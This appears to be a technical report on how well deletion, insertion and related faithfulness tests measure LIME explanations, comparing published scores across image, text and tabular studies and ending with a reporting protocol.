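| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Insertion, VGG16 |
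|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.0980 | 0.7267 | 0.6663 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 | 0.6940 | 0.6167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 | 0.6766 | 0.6149 |
| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.1158 | 0.6618 | 0.5917 |

LIME came second to RISE throughout, but the gap between them is hard to interpret. On VGG16 their deletion areas differ by only 0.0034, and RISE's score had a standard deviation of 0.0025 over three runs. Petsiuk and colleagues give no standard deviation for LIME, whose weights also depend on random masks. RISE used 8,000 masks per photograph on ResNet50 and 4,000 on VGG16, while LIME used 1,000. The comparison also lacks a random-order control, but Agarwal and Nguyen later reported an area of 0.208 for random maps in a similar test, which suggests that LIME did much better than chance.

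RISE's lead probably doesn't come from how the two methods turn model outputs into scores. RISE scores each pixel by the model's mean output over the masks that leave it visible. With a wide kernel, a superpixel's LIME weight is twice the difference between that same mean and the overall mean. The two methods would therefore rank regions identically if they hid the same regions in the same way and used unlimited masked copies of the image (derived here).

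RISE and LIME hid different regions in this comparison. RISE draws coarse 7 × 7 masks, enlarges them so that their edges fade gradually, and shifts each one by a random amount, which gives nearly every pixel its own value. LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same weight. Petsiuk and colleagues attribute LIME's inferior maps to its superpixels.

They also say the scores are better for ResNet50, which they find intuitive because it is the better classifier. That is true of insertion, but all four deletion areas are lower, and so better, on VGG16.

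### The same network, half the score

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) tested nine methods on 100 images each from ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits.

| | MNIST | CIFAR | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, deletion | 0.388 | 0.221 | 0.051 |
| Best method, deletion | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.014 |
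| LIME, insertion | 0.807 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Best method, insertion | 0.979 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

LIME had the worst deletion area of the nine methods on MNIST and the second worst on CIFAR, mostly because of its default segmentation. Bodria and colleagues found that on small images the segmentation sometimes returns a single superpixel covering the whole picture. All the pixels then have the same weight, so the tie-breaking rule decides the entire removal order and the deletion area contains no information about LIME's regression. They say users need to tune the segmentation to get a decent result.

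Petsiuk and colleagues and Bodria and colleagues both measured deletion areas for VGG16 on ImageNet, but LIME's area was 0.101 in the first study and 0.051 in the second. RISE's area fell by a similar proportion, from 0.098 to 0.044, so most of the change must come from the protocol and not from LIME. The studies used different ImageNet photographs and perhaps different replacement values, since one paper describes the value as black and the other as zero. But Grad-CAM's area rose from 0.109 to 0.139, so LIME's lead over Grad-CAM was 0.007 in the first study and 0.088 in the second.

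The difference between LIME and RISE in the survey is too small to rank them. Both scores have a standard deviation of about 0.05 over 100 images, so each average has a standard error of about 0.005, and the difference is 0.007 (derived here). An image-by-image comparison might have been more precise.

The two best methods on ImageNet deletion, LRP and DeepLIFT, both work pixel by pixel. They scored 0.014, well ahead of LIME, but their insertion areas were worse than LIME's (0.28 against 0.34). One would expect this pattern if removing scattered pixels disturbs the network more than removing solid patches does.

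Bodria and colleagues also tested LIME on three collections of film and business reviews. Its deletion areas were 0.634, 0.599 and 0.751, and its insertion areas were 0.620, 0.648 and 0.771. If both tests use the same empty text, adding the most important words first produces the same curve, reversed, as removing the least important words first, so a random ranking should give equal insertion and deletion areas on average. LIME's insertion area minus its deletion area was −0.014, 0.049 and 0.020 (derived here), so its ranking was slightly worse than chance on one collection and barely better on the other two. The other methods did poorly too. Bodria and colleagues point out that removing a single word barely changes the meaning of a text.

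### How the number of masked copies affects the score

LIME's deletion area also depends on how long the user lets it run. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, replaced LIME's regression with a Bayesian one, which combines the masked copies with an estimate from some other source. In the simplest case, with one feature and a constant kernel weight $w$, the combined weight is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \alpha w n}\,\mu_0 + \frac{\alpha w n}{\lambda + \alpha w n}\,\hat{\beta},$$

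where $\mu_0$ is the prior estimate, $\hat{\beta}$ is the estimate from the $n$ masked copies alone, $\alpha$ measures how precise those copies are, and $\lambda$ is the number of copies that the prior estimate counts for. As $n$ grows, the prior estimate has less and less influence.

Zhao and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as the prior estimate and averaged the deletion areas over 1,000 images for each value of $n$. BayLIME did better than LIME, but the gap shrank as $n$ increased. They reported an advantage for BayLIME at roughly 100 to 400 copies, well below the default of 1,000.

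LIME is very unstable with so few copies. Zhao and colleagues ran it three times on a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog, using 100 copies each time, and got three noticeably different explanations. On house-price data, repeated runs agreed poorly with fewer than about 200 copies. A poor deletion area reported for LIME with few copies may therefore reflect sampling noise, which more copies would have reduced.

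### Scores on tables of data

The most informative published scores for LIME come from Hama and colleagues, because they include standard errors and a random-order control. The scores measure the area between the deletion curve and the straight line, and higher is better. The last column below, calculated for this report, shows LIME's lead over random order as a share of Kernel SHAP's lead.

| Data, and what replaces the removed values | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Random order | LIME's share of the lead |
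|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, a similar house | 0.395 | 0.423 | −0.023 | 94% |
| Electron collisions, a similar collision | 15.8 | 16.8 | −0.3 | 95% |
| Electron collisions, a random collision | 10.9 | 11.8 | −3.8 | 94% |
| Electron collisions, average values | 1.4 | 7.6 | −4.3 | 48% |

When deleted feature values were replaced with values from a real house or collision, LIME achieved most of Kernel SHAP's deletion score. On house prices, the gap of 0.028 between their scores is smaller than the standard error of either score (0.032). For the collisions, Kernel SHAP needed 65,536 model evaluations per explanation.

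LIME scored much worse when average values replaced the real ones. Hama and colleagues call the average collision unphysical because its particles have charges near zero, while real particles have a charge of +1 or −1. A reader who saw only the row for average values would conclude that LIME is a poor method for this network, but the second row alone would lead to the opposite conclusion.

LIME did worse in a related test in the survey by Bodria and colleagues. They removed features from census records and correlated each feature's weight with its effect on the model. For two boosted-tree models, LIME's average correlations were 0.03 and 0.08, compared with 0.36 and 0.44 for SHAP. LIME's surrogates nevertheless reproduced the models' outputs almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 and 0.96 on the survey's fidelity measure.

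### LIME on hospital notes

A reader needs to know a lot to interpret a difference between two deletion areas, as a recent claim about medical text shows. For *TT-XAI*, Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2025) collected 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones and trained ModernBERT, a text classifier, to predict whether a patient's hospital stay was longer than the median. They explained its predictions with ordinary LIME, which can mask any word in a note, and with a "focused" version that masks only clinical keywords. The keywords were the top 512 phrases chosen by an extraction program, plus medical terms that a second program recognised.

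Miok and colleagues took 20 long-stay notes that the classifier had labelled correctly, deleted the top-ranked words, and tracked the predicted probability of a long stay. The average area under the curve was 0.742 for ordinary LIME and 0.668 for the focused version. They conclude that the focused explanations capture the evidence better and are more trustworthy.

The paper doesn't give the probability before any words were deleted, so the relative size of the improvement is unclear. If it was 0.80 for both versions, the average drops were 0.058 and 0.132, and the focused version's drop was more than twice as large. If it was 0.95 for both, the drops were 0.208 and 0.282, and the focused version's drop was only about a third larger (derived here).

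The two curves may have started at different probabilities. Miok and colleagues trained one classifier on the original notes and another on lists of keywords, and they don't state clearly which classifier produced each curve. If the curves came from different classifiers, part or all of the gap could come from a difference in the classifiers' confidence.

They also don't state how many words they deleted, so readers can't tell whether the test covers ten words or several hundred, or whether it removed equal amounts of text for both versions. The extraction program can return phrases of two or three words. If the test deleted a whole phrase at each step, it would have removed more text for the focused version than for ordinary LIME by the same point on the curve.

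The paper reports no measure of spread, which matters a great deal with only 20 notes. If the difference between the two areas had a standard deviation above about 0.16 across notes, the average gap of 0.074 could easily be chance (derived here). In the survey by Bodria and colleagues, LIME's deletion areas on text had standard deviations between 0.17 and 0.33. Those figures are for single scores, and differences usually vary less, but they show that a standard deviation of 0.16 would not be unusual.

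The notes often exceed 6,000 tokens, but the classifiers reported by Miok and colleagues process at most 1,024. A classifier with that limit processes only about the first sixth of a 6,000-token note. A word that occurs only in the rest has no effect on the prediction, so deleting it leaves the curve flat. Ordinary LIME should give such words zero weight, but it estimates weights for thousands of words from a limited number of masked copies, so some will get high weights by chance.

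LIME's masking makes this worse. If it deletes words outright, as the standard text version does, the remaining text moves up and the classifier reads further into the note. With half the words deleted, the classifier's 1,024-token input reaches about 2,048 tokens into the original. With 83 per cent deleted, it reaches the end of a 6,000-token note, and the standard sampling scheme deletes at least that share in about one copy in six (derived here). LIME would then attribute effects to words that the classifier doesn't read in the original note.

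These problems don't arise if the program shortened the notes before running LIME, but the paper doesn't mention whether it did. A fairer comparison would run ordinary LIME on only the part of each note that the classifier reads.

The two versions choose from different candidate words, but every keyword is also part of the note. If both versions explain the same classifier and delete the same amount of text, ordinary LIME could in principle return the focused version's ranking, so its lowest possible area is no higher than the focused version's (derived here). Its higher area would then mean that it estimated the weights badly, not that clinical words are inherently better explanations.

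The focused version estimates fewer weights from the same number of copies, which should reduce the noise whether or not the candidate words are clinical. Miok and colleagues could test this by restricting LIME to a random set of the same number of words. Each version would also need a random-order control, because deleting random keywords probably lowers the probability more than deleting random words, many of which are words like "the" and "was". If the two controls also differed by about 0.07, LIME's weights would have contributed nothing to the gap.

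A restricted list also limits what LIME can show. If the classifier relied on a hospital's standard wording, the focused version might not reveal it. Similarly, LIME could not have shown that the husky classifier relied on snow if someone had removed the snow from the list of superpixels.

Three medical specialists rated short explanations that a language model had written, either from the note alone or from the note and its keywords. On average they preferred the explanations written with keywords, scoring them 3.15 out of 5 against 2.58, though one specialist slightly preferred the version without keywords. Miok and colleagues cite this result as further support, but the specialists never rated LIME's weights, and the published prompts give the language model no information about how the classifier reached its prediction. The ratings therefore concern how clear and useful the text was.

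Taken at face value, the gap supports only the claim that, on these 20 notes, deleting the focused version's top words lowered the predicted probability more, on average, than deleting ordinary LIME's top words. That claim doesn't extend to notes the classifier got wrong, and even the most accurate classifier in the paper mislabelled about a quarter of the notes. The easiest way to strengthen the result would be to publish the 20 pairs of curves, including their starting points, for several random seeds.

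### Changing the regions instead of the method

The focused version changed LIME's list of features but not its regression. For images, the equivalent choice is the segmentation. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) measured how much segmentation matters. They split masking methods such as LIME and RISE into steps and recombined the steps into more than 300 procedures. Testing these on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks took nearly a billion model queries.

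The score is the symmetric relevance gain, which is the least-relevant-first area minus the most-relevant-first area, in percentage points. With random masks, LIME and RISE scored as follows.

| Masked copies per photograph | LIME | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| 400 | 24.1 | 22.9 |
| 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.8 | 25.6 |

RISE's lead disappeared once both methods used the same regions, masks and number of copies, as their formulas predict. LIME did badly with 50 copies because it had to estimate up to 49 weights and a constant from them, which left almost no data to average out the noise (derived here). RISE takes simple averages, which are less affected.

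The next table shows how the choice of regions affects the scores. Pihlgren and Främling compared a regular 7 × 7 grid with SLIC, an algorithm that groups nearby pixels of similar colour. They also compared two ways of scoring pixels, either giving every pixel in a region the same score or smoothing the scores across the borders, as RISE does. These results are averages over all the sampling schemes, including some poor ones, so they are lower than the best scores above.

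| Regions | Scores within a region | LIME | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Equal | 15.0 | 15.8 |
| Grid | Smoothed | 16.8 | 17.8 |
| SLIC | Equal | 17.4 | 18.0 |
| SLIC | Smoothed | 18.2 | 18.8 |

Replacing the grid with SLIC raised LIME's score by 2.4 points when all pixels in a region had the same score, while replacing LIME with RISE on the same regions raised it by at most 1.0. LIME with SLIC and smoothing beat RISE on the grid. These results support the paper's conclusion that segmentation and smoothing matter more than the choice of method, although the number of masked copies mattered much more than any of these. Part of the benefit of smoothing may come from the test, which removes individual pixels. Smoothing breaks the ties within each region, so the order in which its pixels are removed is no longer arbitrary.

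The 2018 comparison between LIME and RISE varied the regions, the smoothing and the number of copies at the same time. Its deletion scores therefore show that RISE's complete procedure did better than LIME's, but not that RISE's way of computing importance is more faithful.

### Segmenting documents

Regions that suit photographs can fail on other images. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to classify scanned documents and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They varied only LIME's segmentation, using quickshift, SLIC, regular grids, and boxes that a text-recognition program had drawn around blocks of text. The table lists seven of their nine segmentations in order of increasing deletion area. "Agreement" is the average rank correlation between repeated runs of LIME, and the gap between insertion and deletion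 was calculated for this report.

| Regions | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion | Agreement | Surrogate's $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text boxes only | 0.031 | 0.764 | 0.733 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Quickshift | 0.073 | 0.080 | 0.007 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.084 | 0.389 | 0.305 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| SLIC | 0.089 | 0.374 | 0.285 | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.126 | 0.589 | 0.463 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
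| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.133 | 0.522 | 0.389 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Text boxes and one background region | 0.359 | 0.179 | −0.180 | 0.88 | 0.57 |

Quickshift, LIME's default, has the second-best deletion area of the nine, but the worst insertion area and the least agreement between runs. The gap between its two areas is almost zero, as it would be for a random ranking. The likely reason is that blacking out almost any few fragments of a page makes the classifier's score drop sharply, so every ranking gets a low deletion area. The score then stays low during insertion until most of the page is back.

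In the last row, the surrogate has the highest $R^2$ of the nine and the ranking is stable, but the negative gap means that the ranking did worse than random order would on average. Telnoff and colleagues don't comment on this result, but it shows that neither a good fit nor stable weights guarantee a good deletion score.

The text boxes alone gave the best result on both tests. However, the areas under the curve in different rows are not based on the same removals. The superpixels cover the whole page, but the boxes leave out the margins and the space between blocks of text, so the deletion test for the boxes apparently never removes those parts.

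Telnoff and colleagues also checked the explanations against a known flaw in this document collection. Many of the pages carry identification codes that reveal their class, and earlier studies had found that classifiers often rely on them. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15. LIME with SLIC ranked the code among its top five regions in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, the code's average rank was about 39, and in one case it was 71st. SLIC superpixels often merge the small code with the surrounding background, which dilutes its weight.

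A user could not have learned this from SLIC's average deletion area of 0.089. The comparison somewhat favours text boxes, because Telnoff and colleagues used the text-box ranking to select the 15 documents. Blacking out only the code on each of those pages would have shown directly how much the classifier depended on it.

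## Which other tests check what the deletion area leaves out?

Other tests can catch mistakes that the deletion area misses, though each misses some too. On scanned documents, for example, LIME with its default segmentation had the second-best deletion area of nine versions but the worst insertion area, so anyone who ran only the deletion test would have recommended it.

### Do the top features suffice?

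An insertion test starts with an emptied input and restores features from highest weight to lowest. It measures how much of the score the top features can produce on their own, so a larger area is better. Like the least-relevant-first test, it detects the misplaced superpixel that ordinary deletion misses in the AND model.

Suppose an image has six patches, and a model outputs 1 only if a dog's head, body and legs are all visible. One explanation ranks those three patches first. Another gives all its weight to the head and leaves the other five patches tied. Both get the lowest possible deletion area, 0.083, because removing the head is enough to bring the score to zero. The first has an insertion area of 0.583, while the second averages 0.25 over all ways of breaking the tie (derived here).

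Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, describe a similar pattern in real networks. Their method hides random patches of a photograph and uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) to measure how strongly the model's output depends on whether each patch is visible. Among methods that treat the model as a black box, HSIC had the best deletion area and RISE had the best insertion area on all four networks.

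They attribute this to the shape of the maps, which are sharp for HSIC and spread out for RISE. The first few removals determine most of the deletion area, so a map does well if its peak is exactly on the decisive region. A spread-out map also gives high values to the surroundings, and the test may remove some of those first while the network's score stays high. Insertion starts from a black image, and the network can seldom recognise anything from one small region, so a map does better if it ranks the surroundings high enough to be inserted early.

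To illustrate the effect, they changed HSIC's grid from 6 × 6 to a finer 10 × 10. This improved the deletion area from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion area from 0.402 to 0.340. The finer grid also has 100 scores to estimate instead of 36, so noise may account for part of the lower insertion area.

The table shows some of their results for ResNet50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
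|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.186 | 0.472 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.386 |
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 |
| HSIC | 0.105 | 0.481 |

LIME had the worst deletion area in the comparison, but on insertion it nearly matched HSIC and clearly beat integrated gradients. Scattered holes probably help integrated gradients on deletion, but insertion starts with a few scattered pixels on a black background, which are hard to recognise.

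Novello and colleagues still prefer deletion as a test, because insertion starts so far from the original photograph.

### Are the weights the right size?

Unlike either curve, the surrogate's weighted error depends on the sizes of the weights, because it compares the surrogate's predictions with the model's outputs on masked copies. In the five-word review, three very different sets of weights all had a deletion area of 0.34. If each word has an even chance of being masked and all copies count equally, their mean squared errors are 0, 12.2 and 14.6, even with the best-fitting constant for each set (derived here). The model's output is a probability, so errors that large would make it obvious that the second and third sets fit the model badly.

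The tester should compute this error on masked copies that LIME didn't use in its fit. Even if the model's outputs were pure noise, a least-squares fit with 60 superpixels would reach an $R^2$ of about 0.06 on the copies used to fit it if there were 1,000 of them, and about 0.30 if there were 200 (derived here).

A related measure, infidelity, works for any attribution method. In the notation used for LIME, the definition that Sarpong and Commey give becomes

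$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_j (1-z_j)\,w_j - \bigl(f(x) - f(x_z)\bigr)\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The sum is the drop in score that the weights predict when the masked features are removed, and the second term is the actual drop. Unlike the surrogate's error, infidelity has no adjustable constant, so the weights must account for changes from the model's real score on the intact input. For the guitar model, LIME's weights of 1/2 have an infidelity of 0.125 over the four masks. Weights of 2/3 give the lowest possible infidelity, 0.083 (derived here).

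Novello and colleagues instead used a correlation called µFidelity. They hid random sets containing 20 per cent of the variables and correlated each set's total importance with the drop in score. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change this correlation. Because all the sets are the same size, adding the same number to every weight doesn't change it either, even if that turns negative weights positive (derived here).

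LIME's µFidelity was 0.110 on ResNet50 and 0.000 on EfficientNet, with error bars of about 0.03. LIME is at a disadvantage if the variables are single pixels, because a random fifth of the pixels includes about a fifth of every superpixel. LIME's attribution totals therefore hardly differ between sets, and other effects of removing pixels can easily hide the differences (derived here).

These measures can check a LIME explanation, but they are poor for comparing LIME with other methods. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that for any such measure, one can define an explanation method that minimises it and so scores best by construction. With squared error and Gaussian noise around the input, that method is a version of LIME. As the noise shrinks, the method becomes the plain gradient.

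Ribeiro and colleagues ran a more practical test of the weights' sizes. They marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and checked whether removing them changed a classifier's decision. A simulated user tried to predict this by removing the same features from LIME's surrogate. LIME beat three alternatives for every classifier on two sets of product reviews. However, two of the alternatives list features without sizes, so their simulated users distrusted any prediction whose explanation contained a marked feature, and therefore distrusted too many.

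### Does the ranking match a known model?

All the tests so far infer what matters from the model's outputs. If the model is simple enough to read, a tester can compare the explanation with the model itself. The tester has to judge the explanation against what influences the model's prediction. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes this from what is responsible for the label in the data.

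LIME's original evaluation was a test of this sort. Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, limiting each model to at most 10 features per review. They scored each explanation method by the share of those features that appeared in its own list of up to 10. LIME found over 90 per cent on average for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews.

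One baseline was a greedy procedure that removed the feature contributing most to the predicted class, then the next, until the prediction changed or it had removed 10 features. It did much worse on decision trees than on logistic regression, because changing one feature at a time often has no effect on a tree's prediction. The same problem arises with the OR model, and LIME avoids it by also removing words in combination. The greedy procedure was also at a disadvantage because it stopped as soon as the prediction changed, so it could leave out other features that the model used (derived here).

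A recall of 90 per cent is good evidence that LIME rarely misses a feature in models this simple. But recall doesn't measure the order, signs or sizes of the weights, and it doesn't penalise irrelevant features. If a tree used only four words, a list of those four and six irrelevant ones would have a recall of 100 per cent (derived here). The test also used 15,000 masked copies per explanation, three times the default for text.

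Later results on transparent models were less favourable. In *Evaluating Perturbation-based Post-hoc Explainer Fidelity Using Inherently Interpretable Models*, Sun, Sudjianto and Zhang used small neural networks that are exactly linear within each of many regions of the input space. A software tool extracts the coefficients for the region containing any input, and they used these as the ground truth. They trained networks of increasing complexity on German credit data and compared the top five features for 50 applicants.

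In the most complex network, with 634 linear pieces, LIME ranked an average of only 0.64 out of the top five features in the correct position, compared with 0.94 out of five for Kernel SHAP (both converted from agreement scores). Random rankings of 20 features would average 0.25 out of five (calculated for this report).

Across ten datasets, LIME's rank correlation with the truth ranged from −0.04 to 0.998. Both extremes came from the same aquatic toxicity data, the highest for a small neural network and the lowest for an additive model, which sums a separate curve for each variable. The low value doesn't contradict the proof that LIME finds the best removal order for additive models, because that proof concerns signed weights and features masked with a fixed replacement. Sun and colleagues ranked features by absolute size, and LIME drew new values around each data point.

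Sun and colleagues conclude that LIME and SHAP are too unreliable for high-risk decisions. Their results do show that performance on one model is a poor predictor of performance on another, but part of the disagreement on complex networks may come from the definition of truth. A local coefficient describes the effect of a tiny change in a feature, which can be very different from the effect of removing it. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. The slope there is only 0.034, yet setting $x$ to zero lowers the output by 0.993, so even a coefficient that matched the slope exactly would be a bad guide to the effect of deletion.

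For networks too large to read, a tester can plant a shortcut. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol for text in which the tester adds a telltale word to the training data, confirms that the trained model relies on it, and checks whether explanations rank the word near the top. This tests explanations on a realistic network, but only for the kind of shortcut the tester thought to plant. AttributionLab's hand-built networks let a tester check explanations against more of the mechanism, but they are less realistic.

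### Can a test use only real inputs?

Several of these tests still depend on masked or altered inputs, but explanations can also be compared across inputs that occur in practice. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) propose measuring consistency, the probability that two real inputs with the same explanation also get the same prediction. They show that SHAP is perfectly consistent, because its weights add up to the prediction minus a fixed constant. LIME is not perfectly consistent, because its constant $w_0$ varies from input to input, so two reviews can have identical word weights and opposite predictions.

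Consistency is a weak requirement, though. A program that highlighted the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one would be perfectly consistent (derived here). Consistency is also hard to estimate for LIME because its exact weights almost never repeat. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that verification is impossible unless explanations recur to some extent.

Rawal and colleagues developed a more practical test for tables of data, called AXE. For each data point, it works as follows.

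1. Take the $n$ features with the largest weights in absolute value.
2. Find the $k$ other data points that are most similar on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the original point from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Check whether this matches the model's actual output.

The AXE score is the share of data points for which they match. To test the whole ranking, Rawal and colleagues repeat this for every $n$ and take the area under the resulting curve. In their example, the data form four clusters at the corners of a square, and the model uses only the horizontal position. An explanation that names the horizontal position scores about 1, because neighbours with a similar horizontal position all get the same output. An explanation that names the vertical position scores about 0.5, because neighbours with a similar vertical position are split between the two outputs.

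Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models that discriminate by race or sex but not on the altered inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. A good test should score explanations that name the protected attribute above ones that name a harmless decoy. AXE did so in all ten settings. They compared it with two tests that add random noise to features and record the change in output. PGI, which perturbs the top-ranked features, failed in three settings, and PGU, which perturbs the lowest-ranked features, failed in seven.

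Some of PGI's successes were also misleading. For one model of reoffending built to fool LIME, explanations that named race scored higher on PGI (0.006) than those that named the decoy (0), which counts as a success. But explanations that named other features, which the model did not use for its real decisions, scored higher still (0.067).

These results support the suspicion that a deletion test can share LIME's blind spot, since PGI and deletion both query the model on artificial inputs. But AXE has a serious weakness of its own. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) restates the procedure and gives its premise, which is that important features should predict the model's output better than unimportant ones. However, a feature can predict the output without influencing it. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and postcode is a close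 guide to income. Applicants with similar postcodes would mostly get the same decision, so AXE would give a high score to an explanation that named postcode (derived here). A deletion test would not make this mistake, because changing the postcode never changes the decision.

AXE scores also depend on how often the model gives each output. If a model approves 90 per cent of applicants, neighbours chosen on an irrelevant feature will usually predict approval, and the explanation will score about 0.9 (derived here). AXE uses the sizes of the weights only to rank the features, and does not use their signs. Rawal and colleagues restrict it to tabular data. It would be hard to apply to photographs because a given pixel shows different things in different pictures.

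### How far do the tests agree?

Several of these tests are meant to measure the same thing, so their results should agree. But according to Sarpong and Commey, Tomsett and colleagues found that popular faithfulness measures correlate only weakly, and that the explanation method that scores best on one is often the worst on another.

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example in which four methods explain a classifier's prediction for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME ranked first on the share of words that had to be removed before the prediction changed, but last on sufficiency. The method that leaves out one word at a time ranked last on the first measure and first on sufficiency.

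To find out which measures are more reliable, Chan and colleagues checked how often each one rated a real explanation as more faithful than random scores for the same text. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers, and drew the real explanations from LIME and other methods. The table shows the averages for four of their six measures. The other two, both correlations, averaged between 67 and 75 per cent.

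| Measure | BERT | Older type of network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 77% | 76% |
| Sufficiency | 74% | 75% |
| Share of words removed before the class changes | 68% | 64% |
| Whether removing the top word changes the class | 8% | 10% |

The last measure does so badly because removing one word rarely changes the class, so most pairs are tied, and ties don't count as successes. Comprehensiveness, the measure here most similar to the deletion area, was the best on average, but it still ranked random scores above the real explanation for about a quarter of the texts. A single deletion curve is therefore weak evidence. With 20 independent texts and a success rate of 76 per cent, the real explanations would come out ahead on most of the texts about 99 per cent of the time (derived here). Telling LIME from another real method would usually take more texts, since the differences are smaller.

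Chan and colleagues assume that real explanations are nearly always more faithful than random ones. This assumption is doubtful for LIME on text, which barely beat chance in the survey by Bodria and colleagues. If a fifth of the real explanations were no better than random, even a perfect measure would rate the real ones higher only 90 per cent of the time (derived here). Some of the apparent failures may therefore be due to the explanations rather than the measures.

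Rawal and colleagues report a worse result on tabular data, where PGI and PGU ranked a random explanation method particularly well among the seven compared. PGI's noise level is a likely reason. If the noise is too small to move an input across the model's decision boundary, the output doesn't change, and the right feature scores zero along with the wrong ones. More noise avoids this but makes the inputs less realistic. Deletion has no noise level, but its replacement value raises a similar problem.

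### A protocol for a deletion test of LIME

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. It covers the model output, the features, the replacement values, the sampling and the known weaknesses of the method. It also includes at least one measure of faithfulness, one measure of stability, and a check that the explanation changes when the model's weights are randomised or its training labels are shuffled. The checklist isn't specific to LIME or deletion, so the table adapts it to a deletion test and adds controls for the problems described in earlier sections.

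| What to report | Failure it detects |
|---|---|
| The output tracked, the inputs chosen and the mean score before any removal | A gap that comes from the model's confidence |
| LIME's features, and how signs and ties determine the removal order | An order that LIME's weights did not determine |
| LIME's replacement value and the test's, with a second run in which they match | A poor score caused by the mismatch |
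| The number of masked copies, and the spread over at least five random seeds | A ranking that is mostly sampling noise |
| The area for random orders of the same features | A low area that almost any order would get |
| The insertion or least-relevant-first area | Misplaced features that interactions hide |
| The surrogate's error on new masks, with a separate figure for masks that hide few features | Weights of the wrong size, or a poor fit near the input |
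| LIME's ranking after the model's weights are randomised | A ranking that reflects the procedure instead of the model |
| LIME's rank for a planted shortcut that the model is known to use | An error that LIME and the deletion test share |
| For comparisons, the average difference per input and its standard error | A gap that could be chance |

Most of these tests take little compute. For an image with 60 superpixels, five LIME runs with their deletion and insertion curves, twenty random orders and 200 new masks take about 7,000 model queries, seven times as many as a single LIME explanation (derived here). The planted shortcut takes more work because someone has to train a model that uses it.
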